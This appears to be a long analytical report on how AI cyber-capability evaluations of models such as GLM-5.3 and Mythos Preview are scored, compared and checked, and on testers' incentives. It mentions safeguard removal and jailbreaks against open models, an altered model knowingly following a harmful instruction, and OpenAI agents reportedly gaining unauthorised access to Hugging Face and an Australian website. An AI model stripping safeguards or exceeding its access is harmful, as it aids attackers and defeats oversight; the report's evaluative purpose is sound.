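Fangcun tested DeepSeek's model through its public service, so it could observe signs of recognition but couldn't run either of these checks. Open weights should therefore make hidden ability easier to find, though a tester could still miss it.

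### What private tests cost

Private tasks are the main defence against contamination and training for the test, but outsiders can't inspect them. Anyone can examine ExploitBench's 41 flaws and argue that they are too easy or poorly chosen. With PortBench, outsiders have to rely on CAISI to ensure that the tasks are fair, the hidden tests work and nothing has leaked. The problem is worse when a company uses a private test to compare its model with a competitor's, because it may have unintentionally chosen tasks that suit its own.

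A company may also have used its internal benchmark for months while developing its own models. Even if it never trained on the questions, it could have favoured versions that scored well on them. This would bias the comparison against the competitor, as would a lab's greater experience of running its own model.

Private test questions can also leak to some developers but not others. CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 itself, so Z.ai never received the questions, but it tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so those questions left its control. Contracts may prevent the companies from keeping the questions or training on them, but if not, reusing the same private test could eventually favour American models over Chinese ones.

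Testing on both public and private tasks avoids some of these problems. Others can repeat the work on the public tasks, and the private tasks show whether the result holds up when the developer couldn't have prepared. A lab can also publish a digital fingerprint of its private tasks before testing and release the tasks when it stops using them. Outsiders could then confirm that the lab hadn't changed the tasks after seeing the scores. However, they would have to wait for the release, and tasks that would help an attacker might never be safe to publish.

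## Why tests of the same model give different answers

Reports on the same model can leave very different impressions even when every score is sound. Z.ai, CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular published cyber results for GLM-5.3 between August and October 2026. Depending on which results they saw, readers could conclude that the model had overtaken one of Anthropic's newest models, nearly matched an older one, trailed the leading American systems by four months, or failed most of the attacks it attempted.

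In the table, Z.ai's figures come from its model card and Anthropic's from Kumari and Tom's Hardware. The Straits Times gives the results from CAISI and Irregular. Claude Fable 5 is a newer Anthropic model than Mythos Preview.

| Tester | Test | What the score counts | Comparison model | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | CyberGym | Known flaws triggered, one try each | Fable 5 | 84.5% | 83.8% |
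| Z.ai, August | ExploitGym, two hours | Tasks solved, out of 869 | Fable 5 | 105 | 181 |
| Z.ai, August | ExploitBench | Capability flags, three runs combined | Fable 5 | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| CAISI, September | Cyber assessment | Gap in months | Leading US systems | About four months behind | – |
| Anthropic, September | ExploitBench | Complete exploits, every attempt counted | Mythos Preview | 50 of 410 (12%) | 56 of 410 (14%) |
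| Anthropic, September | Internal binary exploitation | Full control of a program's execution | Mythos Preview | 4% | 6% |
| Irregular, October | Multi-stage attack scenarios | Scenarios completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra, on a different set | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 |

Most of these results are compatible. The testers counted different things, set different limits and chose different comparison models.

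### Flags, exploits and attempts

Z.ai's 54.4% and Anthropic's 12% both come from ExploitBench, but Z.ai counted capability flags and Anthropic counted complete exploits. According to Z.ai's model card, the company combined the flags that GLM-5.3 earned on each task across three runs, then averaged over the 41 tasks.

One model could easily produce both figures. If all 16 flags apply to each of the 41 flaws, there are 656 flags in total. The model might build a complete exploit for five of the flaws on every attempt, which would earn 80 flags. On each of the other 36, it might trigger the flaw and get some control of memory inside the sandbox, which would earn seven or eight flags, or about 277 in all. Its flag score would be 357 out of 656, or 54.4%, and it would have built a complete exploit in 12.2% of its attempts.

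Combining runs also raises a score. If a model has a one-in-three chance of earning a given flag in each independent run, it has a 70% chance of earning it at least once in three runs. Anthropic's figure, by contrast, includes every failed attempt.

Irregular credited GLM-5.3 with solving a scenario if it succeeded at least once. Anthropic's test had ten attempts at each of 41 flaws, and 50 attempts succeeded. Under Irregular's rule, the score could have been anywhere from 5 flaws to all 41, depending on how those successes were spread across the flaws. A score of this kind also rises with the number of attempts.

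Mythos Preview's ExploitBench results vary just as much. CAISI found that it captured 57.2% of the flags, Lee and Brumley found that it built complete exploits for 44% of the flaws, and Anthropic found that it succeeded in 14% of attempts.

Z.ai's 54.4% should be compared with the 57.2%, since both count flags. By that measure, GLM-5.3 was less than three points behind Mythos Preview, which fits Anthropic's result quite well. The comparison is only approximate, because Z.ai and CAISI used different software. Z.ai also reported slightly higher scores than CAISI for two older models: 24.4% against 21.4% for GLM-5.2, and 40.0% against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 might therefore have scored a little over 50% in CAISI's set-up, which is still closer to Mythos Preview than to Opus 4.8.

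Testers can also disagree about which successes count. noze reports that, depending on the model, 36% to 83% of flags captured on ExploitBench came from the flaw the task intended. A tester who excluded the rest, which came from other flaws, would publish a lower score.

### Harness and limits

The same institute can get different scores for the same model. CAISI's July report scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, while its joint assessment with UK AISI, published later that month, gives 24%. Neither document explains the difference. A gap of two or three points between different testers' reports may therefore not be meaningful.

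Harnesses can cause larger differences. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect. Lee and Brumley tested this effect. In their standard harness, GPT-5.5 used one flaw to redirect the engine but could not run code of its choosing. In OpenAI's own tool, it used the same flaw to run code of its choosing. They also found that coaching models partway through an attempt helped some and hurt others. Even when every model is tested in the same harness, that harness may suit some models better than others.

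Z.ai's ExploitGym results show how much a time limit can affect scores. To adjust for differences in server speed, Z.ai calculated each model's time using a typical speed of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 can produce at most 828,000 tokens in two hours, and Kimi K3 can produce at most 288,000. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in that time and Kimi K3 solved 36.

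Z.ai also ran the models for six hours, in which Kimi K3 could produce up to 864,000 tokens and solved 70 tasks. With roughly equal tokens, GLM-5.3's lead falls from almost 3:1 to 3:2. The two-hour comparison is more relevant to an attacker in a hurry who rents the models at those speeds, but the equal-token comparison is a better measure of skill.

Testers can also give each model the same budget in money. UK AISI instead allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated company network. At the developers' advertised prices, this cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $85, an attacker could buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or seven billion from DeepSeek. The extra tokens might not help much, since GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. But an attacker could also use the money to attack more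 targets.

### Which tasks the model attempted

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym. The lead was 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 of 1,507 tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points if the tasks are independent, so the result is better described as a tie.

CyberGym also has four levels, which give the model different amounts of information about the flaw. According to the benchmark's results, as relayed by noze, an older model, GPT-4.1, succeeded on 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Z.ai didn't state in its model card which level it used for GLM-5.3. It had submitted earlier models to the benchmark's leaderboard, where GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% at Level 1, but GLM-5.3 was not there on 18 August. Anyone who compares 84.5% with a leaderboard score has to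 assume that Z.ai used the same level.

The difference between task sets matters more for Irregular's results. Irregular's scenarios come from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of attacks with several dependent steps. GLM-5.3's three completions were the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate evaluations.

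If the two sets of scenarios were equally hard and the models equally able, chance would produce a gap as large as 9 of 10 against 3 of 13 only about 0.2% of the time. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the sets may have differed in difficulty. GLM-5.3's 13 scenarios could include several that GPT-6 Astra would also have failed, or Astra's ten could have been harder. Irregular could largely settle this by publishing both models' results on any scenarios the sets share. Until then, the results are good evidence that Astra is ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

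### Safeguards on the comparison model

Sources differ on which model Z.ai used for comparison. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the 78.0% score on ExploitBench to Claude Mythos 5, but the model card lists it under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". "Fallback" presumably means another model took over when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request.

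If so, the 78.0% may understate what Fable 5 could do without safeguards. Suppose it would capture 85% of the flags on its own, but its safeguards pass a quarter of the tasks to a weaker model that captures 57%. The combined score would be 78% (0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 57). That might fairly measure what a customer gets, but it would make GLM-5.3 look seven points closer to the underlying model than it is.

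Capability tests that switch those safeguards off, as CAISI's did, may show wider gaps than tests of the products on sale.

### How the choice of baseline changes the headline

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*), and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four months and a week later. If GLM-5.3 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, then "nearly matches Mythos Preview" and "about four months behind" describe the same result, even though the first sounds alarming and the second fairly reassuring.

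CAISI's estimate may reflect more than the ability to build exploits, so it may not measure the same thing as Anthropic's. But the two estimates seem to agree. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI's September report found GLM-5.3's ability to automate exploits similar to that of Mythos. Fasano and colleagues cite the CAISI report in their own.

Anthropic could truthfully have written a different headline by choosing another of its own models as the baseline. A free Chinese model beat Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in February, which solved none of the tasks on the internal benchmark. The best Chinese model was well behind Fable 5, however, capturing 54% of ExploitBench's flags to Fable 5's 78%. The gap would probably have looked wider with an even newer model as the baseline.

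Mythos Preview was a sensible baseline for Anthropic, which had restricted that model and wanted to know when attackers could get one like it. A newer baseline is more useful for judging how far ahead American companies are. Anthropic also had an interest in the more alarming comparison, which is a reason to publish both comparisons. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with recent American models and published the scores even though those models clearly beat it at building exploits.

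### Combining many tests into one number

A tester may want to combine many scores into a single measure of ability. CAISI does this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Percentages from a hard paper and an easy one can't be compared directly, but the method can estimate how hard each question was and how able each student is.

CAISI gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty. In its simplest form, with both measured in points, the chance that a model with ability A solves a task of difficulty D is:

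P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. Every extra 400 points multiplies its odds of success by ten, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. (Chess ratings use the same scale.)

If two models are 100 points apart, their odds of solving a task differ by a factor of 10^(100/400), or 1.78. When the stronger model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. The weaker model's odds are then 1/1.78, or 0.56, so it solves the task 0.56/1.56, or about 36%, of the time. On an easier task that the stronger model solves 90% of the time, the weaker one succeeds about 83% of the time. On a hard task that the stronger model solves 10% of the time, the weaker one succeeds about 6% of the time. The same 100 points can therefore appear as a gap of 14 percentage points or of four, depending on how hard the task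 is.

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. A task that nearly every model fails gets a high difficulty. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap. For example, CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on its hacking puzzles at 32% after running only some of them. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate overall capability, and calculated cyber capability separately.

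CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well. But it assumes that a single number describes each model's ability, so the gap in points between two models should be the same on every test. Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 and Fable 5 don't fit that assumption well. On CAISI's scale, the scores place GLM-5.3 about 9 points ahead of Fable 5 on CyberGym, but about 113 behind on two-hour ExploitGym and 189 behind on ExploitBench. Converting the scores to this scale is rough because it treats all the tasks in a test as equally hard, but the differences are too large to ignore.

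CAISI's own results have the same problem. GPT-5.5 is about 39 points ahead of Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles and about 116 behind on ExploitBench, so their combined ranking depends on how much each test counts. There are 285 puzzles and 41 ExploitBench tasks. If every task counted equally, the puzzles would have about seven times the weight, but someone worried mainly about new exploits might want ExploitBench to count more than the puzzles.

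This matters particularly for Kimi K3, because UK AISI and CAISI had results only from ExploitBench. The estimate's wider margin of error presumably allows for the small number of tasks, but perhaps not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is relatively better or worse at other kinds of hacking. If the institutes had judged GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench alone, they would have ranked it well below Mythos Preview and missed its lead on the puzzles.

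### The gap in months

A gap in points means little to most readers, so testers often convert it into months. The gap in months is how much earlier than the tested model a leading model of equal measured ability came out. UK AISI finds the closed model with the most similar results and counts the months between the two releases. CAISI also names the most similar model, and draws a trend line through each country's leading models since OpenAI's o1.

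UK AISI's study of open-weight models shows how much a model's results depend on the task. The institute tested GLM-5.2 on 70 narrow cyber tasks. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the eight hardest usually need an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been the leading models four months earlier. But on a simulated company network, where each model had ten attempts, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

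Other estimates for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro vary in the same way:

| Model | Tester | What the tester measured | Closest earlier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
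| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | All subjects | – | About 8 months |

The last figure comes from CAISI's separate evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. No single figure is the true gap, because the relevant one depends on what an attacker wants to do. For GLM-5.2, the four-month gap on narrow tasks is more relevant to a criminal group that only needs help with an exploit, while the seven-month gap is more relevant to a group that wants a model to work on its own inside a company's network. UK AISI considers the seven-month result weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks to test on. The institute also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. UK AISI's gaps may also be slightly too large, since the institute made no special effort to get the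 best out of the open-weight models.

A gap in months also depends on when companies release their models. If an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, a Chinese model that matches it in August is four months behind measured from the American model's release, but seven months behind measured from when it was finished.

Limited releases make a model's lag harder to measure. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but never sold it to the public. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers publicly released models, while its GLM-5.2 report includes scores for Mythos Preview. Suppose the first equally capable public model came out in June. A tester who counted only public models would then put GLM-5.3 two months behind instead of four. GLM-5.3's own release date is also debatable, because its weights came out two weeks after the hosted model. The later date may be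 better for assessing misuse.

The same gap can also mean different levels of danger at different times. In June, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on cyber, which put it level with Opus 4.6. In August, GLM-5.3 was also about four months behind, which put it roughly level with Mythos Preview. Over those two months, Z.ai's score on ExploitBench rose from 24% to 54%, and its best model went from solving none of Anthropic's internal exploitation tasks to solving four in 100. The gap stayed the same because the American models had improved sharply four months earlier. UK AISI describes the jumps from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April as among the largest since it began testing.

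A gap in months is more useful for planning. UK AISI treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before an ability found only in closed models becomes freely available. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability today and the gap is four to seven months, a hospital has roughly that long to improve its defences. This assumes that the gap stays the same, but UK AISI had measured six to ten months for most of 2025. It also cautioned that it couldn't predict from the newer figure of four to seven months whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of April. GLM-5.3 seems to have matched Mythos Preview's jump in roughly that time.

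### What a report has to state

Readers can compare two results only if both reports give at least:

- the exact version of every model, including the comparison models, and which safeguards the tester left on;
- the tasks the models attempted, with the benchmark's version and difficulty level;
- what counts as a success, and how the tester combined repeated attempts;
- the harness and the limits on turns, tokens, time or money, including any adjustment for speed;
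- who ran the comparison models, and whether they used the same set-up;
- the number of attempts and the margin of error;
- for a gap in months, the earlier model of equal ability, its release date, and the rule for deciding which models count as leading.

Z.ai's model card documents its ExploitBench test fairly well. It gives the harness, the limit of 300 rounds and the way Z.ai combined its runs, but not who ran Fable 5 or a margin of error. A reader can sometimes correct for one difference between two reports, such as the difference in tokens between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on ExploitGym, but if there are four or five, someone usually has to run the models again.

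Testers could make their results much easier to compare by all including one model that anyone can download, in the same version and with the same settings. GLM-5.2 would do, since Z.ai, CAISI, UK AISI and Anthropic have all tested it already. If one tester's score for GLM-5.2 were five points higher than another's on the same benchmark, readers would know, before drawing any conclusion about GLM-5.3, that the testers' set-ups differed.

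## What outsiders can check in a lab's published result

Even when a lab states every version, limit and margin of error, outsiders can't check its result if they lack access to the test or the comparison model. They then have to trust the lab, which is harder when the lab competes with the company whose model it tested.

### Five forms of report

Labs report on rivals' models in at least five ways, listed here from the least checkable to the most. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests.)

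| Form | What outsiders usually get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Nothing directly | – |
| Spoken remark | A claim, perhaps with no model version or number | Dario Amodei on DeepSeek, 2025 |
| Comparison inside a paper or system card | Scores and some methods, in a study of the lab's own model | OpenAI's gpt-oss study |
| Public post | The main results and some of the methods | Anthropic on GLM-5.3 |
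| Full report with methods | Settings, limits, tasks and margins of error | CAISI's 21 pages on GLM-5.2 |

Officials may learn the most from a private briefing, where they can ask questions and look at transcripts, but the public hears only what those officials later say. If a senator says he has seen worrying evidence about a Chinese model, outsiders can't tell whether that evidence was a working exploit or a bar chart.

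Most people learn about a public post from the press, which can introduce errors. Tom's Hardware dates CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 to late September, but Fasano and colleagues give 17 September. Tom's Hardware also says that Anthropic spent 2,200 GPU-hours removing refusals from the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, while ITmedia gives that figure for GLM-5.3. Anyone estimating how much computing an attacker would need to do the same would have to check Anthropic's own account to learn which model the figure applies to.

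A brief claim can be easier to check than a long report. If someone mentions on a podcast that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 12% of its attempts on ExploitBench, anyone with the hardware can test the claim. By contrast, a fifty-page report on a secret benchmark might give outsiders nothing to rerun.

### Amodei's remark about DeepSeek

Schneider (2025) interviewed Amodei for *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. The interview came out on 5 February. Near the end, Schneider asked whether Amodei had anything to say to DeepSeek.

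According to the ChinaTalk transcript, Amodei said that Anthropic's national-security tests check whether models will produce information about bioweapons that isn't on Google or easy to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other that Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information". He didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but said they might be later that year or the next. He also said that DeepSeek's engineers seemed talented and urged them to take AI risks seriously.

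The remark gives a fair idea of what Anthropic was testing for, but it leaves out most of what someone would need to check it:

- Which model Anthropic tested. Amodei had discussed both V3 and R1 earlier in the interview, and he referred first to DeepSeek's models and then to a single model.
- Whether Anthropic used DeepSeek's own service or a downloaded copy.
- The questions, or even how many there were.
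- The scores. A model that answered every question would be the worst whether the next worst answered 98% of them or 20%.
- The comparison models. They could have been the leading American models or a mixture of old and new ones.
- Whether the answers were correct.

A short written note could have supplied all this except the questions without helping anyone make a weapon, though it would be unreasonable to expect that much in an unprepared answer. Amodei's caveat also made the claim much less alarming. Earlier in the interview, he had said that cooperation between the United States and China would require really strong evidence of a threat to every country. His claim about DeepSeek, as he stated it, could not serve as that evidence.

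Because DeepSeek had published its weights, outsiders could check whether its models refused questions about bioweapons, but not whether DeepSeek's model was the worst Anthropic had tested. CAISI's evaluation nearly eight months later included R1 and found that DeepSeek's models were far more likely than American ones to comply with malicious requests. This fits what Amodei said about weak refusals, but CAISI used jailbreaks, and TechRepublic's examples are phishing and malware, not biology.

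### The tested model, the test and the baseline

A result that compares two models has three parts: the tested model, the test and the baseline. Each may be open or closed to outsiders, which determines what they can check:

- If all three are open, anyone with enough money can repeat the whole comparison.
- If only the baseline is closed, outsiders can check the rival's score but not how it compares.
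- If the test is closed, they can't check either score, although they can run a different test and see whether it points the same way.
- If the tested model is closed, they depend on its owner, who can change it or withdraw it.

For Amodei's remark, the tested model was open once someone guessed which one he meant, the test was closed and he didn't name the baseline. Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3 are easier to check, but some much more than others:

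| Anthropic's finding | Tested model | Test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench: 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 | Open | Open | Mythos Preview: restricted |
| Internal binary-exploitation benchmark: 4%, against 6% | Open | Closed | Mythos Preview: restricted. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: open |
| Browser exploit built from previously unknown flaws | Open | Closed while the flaws are secret | None |
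| Exploit built from two known flaws for $20.40 | Open (GLM-5.3-Flash) | Partly open: the flaws are public | None |
| Safeguards bypassed 64% to 100% of the time | Open, and others have published altered copies | Partly open: anyone can try the same techniques | Claude with its safeguards: open to customers, but Anthropic can change it |

The ExploitBench result is the easiest to check. Someone who repeated it with the same set-up wouldn't get exactly 50 exploits, because luck affects each attempt, but they should usually get between about 31 and 69. The standard deviation of the difference between two such counts is at most √(2 × 410 × 0.122 × 0.878), or about 9.4, and the range extends two standard deviations either side of 50. A count of 20 or 90 would suggest that the set-ups differed or that someone had made a mistake.

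An outsider couldn't check Mythos Preview's 56 exploits unless they worked for one of the organisations with access to the model. CAISI has also tested Mythos Preview, so the public doesn't depend only on Anthropic for evidence of its abilities. But CAISI reported the percentage of flags the model captured, which can't confirm a count of complete exploits.

The browser exploit may be Anthropic's most important finding, but outsiders can check very little of it for now. Kumari reports that Anthropic disclosed the flaws to the browser's maintainer and was reviewing those it found in other software for disclosure. Anthropic is right to keep the flaws secret in the meantime, since publishing the exploit would put the browser's users at risk.

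The maintainer can already confirm that the flaws exist and that the exploit works, and others can do so once the flaws are fixed and public. But the exploit alone doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 found the flaws or how much the researcher helped. Checking that would require the session transcript, which Anthropic could publish after the fix, with the most dangerous details removed if necessary.

The $20.40 trial is easier to repeat. Kumari names one of the two flaws, a Chrome vulnerability listed as CVE-2026-11645. Someone with GLM-5.3-Flash, both flaws and eight hours could test whether the model builds an exploit. A single failure would be only weak evidence that Anthropic's trial didn't happen as described, since nobody outside the company knows how often the model succeeds. Twenty attempts without a success would be much stronger evidence.

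### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic and Z.ai compete for some of the same customers. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide in June after Washington decided to block foreign access to it. Businesses that lost access to Claude that month could have turned to GLM-5.2. Reading that Z.ai's next model has weak safeguards might make a business more inclined to stay with Claude.

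Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic is considering going public. It suggests that the company's report could reflect closed labs' resentment of cheaper open models that take their customers, but calls this "mere speculation". It also argues that removing refusals from an open model is too common to be much of a discovery, and that misuse may be harder to achieve than Anthropic would like people to think.

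Anthropic also argues for government tests and safeguards that would affect its rival, Z.ai. These could apply to Claude as well as to GLM-5.3's successors, but Anthropic would probably find them easier to meet because it already keeps its weights private. A strict enough rule could stop Z.ai from publishing weights at all.

Amodei's earlier comments complicate the idea that Anthropic objects to open weights for commercial reasons. In the 2025 interview, he said that a model's strength accounted for 80% to 90% of how much it mattered as a competitor, and that the availability of its weights was mostly a red herring. If he still believes this, he should expect GLM-5.3 to threaten Anthropic's sales almost as much with its weights kept private. He also called the security difference between open and closed models overblown for some purposes, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's current position.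 But he made an exception for very powerful models, and Anthropic argues that GLM-5.3 is now one, at least for cyberattacks.

A lab's announcement is less informative when the lab has an interest in the result, though the result may still be true. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If a neutral tester would raise the alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, its alarm should raise the reader's estimate to 79%. If a competitor would also raise the alarm for 90% of dangerous models, but for 45% of harmless ones, its alarm should raise the estimate only to 46%. The competitor would raise fewer false alarms if it expected others to rerun its tests and embarrass it.

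### Chinese criticism and the replies to it

A similar argument appears in the Chinese press. On 14 October, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a summit in Dublin that businesses should consider the security of Chinese models and would want to use more Western ones for cyber work. The state-run Global Times (2026) interviewed Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing. He said commercial competition was "undoubtedly" a factor in her remarks, and that claims of security risk also protect OpenAI's commercial interests. He warned that companies that use security to discredit competitors without clear technical evidence may lead customers to doubt those companies' own models.

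Xiang was answering Friar, but his point about motive applies to Anthropic too. His point about evidence applies mainly to Friar, whose reported remarks included no test results, while Anthropic published scores that others can partly check. Global Times also quotes an expert who says security depends on how a company deploys a model, isolates its data and controls access, not on the developer's nationality. This is a good reply to Friar's advice about which model to buy, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's concern, because an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately won't add those controls.

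Global Times adds that OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face's systems and that one of its agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian public website. Both incidents are good reasons to question how well OpenAI controls its models, but they are not evidence that GLM-5.3 is safer than Anthropic says.

Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* argues that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests, which makes checking harder for outsiders. Z.ai had published a ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, and said it included only those that were already public. It then removed the ledger, which outsiders could have compared with Anthropic's claims. Its website now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. The article infers that the Chinese government may prevent companies from disclosing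 more, which is plausible but not established.

Others reached similar conclusions about what GLM-5.3 can do, which is the best reply to doubts about Anthropic's motives. CAISI published before Anthropic did and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at that point. According to Kumari, Anthropic said its findings broadly matched CAISI's. Because the weights are open, critics can also try to disprove Anthropic's findings. For example, Z.ai could run the same 410 attempts and publish the results.

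Axios reports that Z.ai itself warned about how good GLM-5.3 was at finding and exploiting flaws. That warning is weaker support than it appears, because Z.ai and Anthropic both benefit when GLM-5.3 looks powerful. Z.ai sells the model, and Anthropic gains a stronger case for restrictions. Confirmation from CAISI is therefore worth more than confirmation from Z.ai.

Anthropic's claim that simple techniques bypass Z.ai's safeguards makes Z.ai look careless, so Z.ai has good reason to look for mistakes in it. Anyone with the model's weights can also test this claim. The claim that weak safeguards "significantly increase" what malicious actors can do is harder to check, because rerunning the tests can't show who the attackers are or what else they could use.

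### How independent government institutes are

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so it works for a government that has a policy on Chinese AI, though it doesn't sell a competing model. TechRepublic reports that CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek falls under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which requires federal testing of frontier Chinese models. The programme is also meant to track foreign adoption and gauge the balance of global competition. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" when commenting on the evaluation.

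Lutnick's statement went well beyond the results. CAISI gave companies good reasons to be careful with DeepSeek's agents, but tests of three models from one developer can't show that relying on foreign AI in general is dangerous. The choice of figures can also make a difference look larger. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for one DeepSeek model, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The fourfold figure seems to fit the answers in Chinese, while the gap in English was only two or three percentage points.

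CAISI's mandate probably affects which models it tests more than how they score. If an institute regularly publishes reports on Chinese models, readers will hear about the weaknesses of Chinese models more often than those of, say, French models, even if every result is accurate.

It is also unclear which way political pressure would push the scores. Officials who want other countries to buy American AI would like Chinese models to look poor, while those who want tighter controls might like them to look strong. CAISI has published results that suit neither group very well. It called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", and it confirmed two of Z.ai's own benchmark scores. This suggests CAISI's scores are more trustworthy than a minister's summary of them.

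The government institutes CAISI and UK AISI also need the American labs' cooperation to test Claude and GPT models without their filters. They might hesitate to embarrass a company whose cooperation they will soon need again. There is no public sign that this influenced the results for Chinese models, but it is a reason not to treat the institutes as complete outsiders.

Japan's institute also found a sharp rise in ability between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so American policy is less likely to explain the result. But Japan is an American ally. The most persuasive confirmation of Anthropic's safeguards results would come from a Chinese institute that ran the same tests, because it would have little to gain from agreeing.

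### Results that stay unpublished

Suppose a lab tests ten Chinese models on an exploit benchmark. Nine build no exploits, one builds them in 12% of its attempts, and the lab publishes only the 12% result. The report could be accurate, but readers couldn't tell whether the model was an exception or typical of Chinese models. A government might reasonably respond to an exception by talking to one developer, but it would have a much larger problem if the model were typical.

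A lab that tests several models and reports only the highest score can also mistake luck for a finding. If each of ten harmless models has a 5% chance of getting an alarming score by accident, there is a 40% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and that the lab will publish a false alarm. This matters less for a working exploit, which can't be a statistical accident, than for a modest difference between two percentages.

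Anthropic avoided part of this problem by also reporting that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on its internal benchmark. Readers would know more if Anthropic listed every foreign model it tested that year, including those it had nothing to report about.

A lab can also choose which results to publish from its tests of a single model. Kumari describes a screenshot from Anthropic in which the altered GLM-5.3 identifies the risks of a harmful instruction and follows it anyway. The screenshot shows that this happened once, but to judge whether it was typical, a reader would need to know how many similar conversations there were and what happened in them.

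If a lab publishes cyber results and says nothing about biology, it may have run no biological tests, run them and found nothing, or kept the results private because they were hazardous. The lab could usually say which is true in one sentence without revealing anything dangerous.

Government institutes also leave results unpublished. UK AISI did not at first publish its evaluations of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It disclosed the result in 2026, in its first public analysis of the gap. Without that earlier figure, readers couldn't have seen that the gap had narrowed.

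### What would make results easier to check

Several remedies could help, and most already exist in some form. They fix different problems, so a lab would need more than one:

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave | In use by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint government tests | Reliance on a company with a competing product | The governments' own policy aims | Yes, for Kimi K3 |
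| Outside auditors with confidential access | Closed tests, restricted baselines and unreported failures | The lab's control over what it asks them to review | Partly, for a lab's tests of its own models |
| Shared private test sets | Training for the test, and tests that suit one lab's models | Selective publication | Partly, in biology |
| Metrics fixed in advance | Choosing a measure or baseline after seeing the scores | Badly chosen metrics | Partly, where institutes reuse the same tests |
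| Right of reply for the developer | Set-up mistakes and missing explanations | Disputes that depend on secret evidence | Yes, between OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Tests with the developer's consent | Limited access and unfamiliar settings | The testers' commercial interests | Yes, between the same two companies |

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on both public and private benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat some of the work. They published the results on 23 July and updated the page on 12 August, but the page doesn't say what they changed. A short list of corrections would help anyone who relied on the July version.

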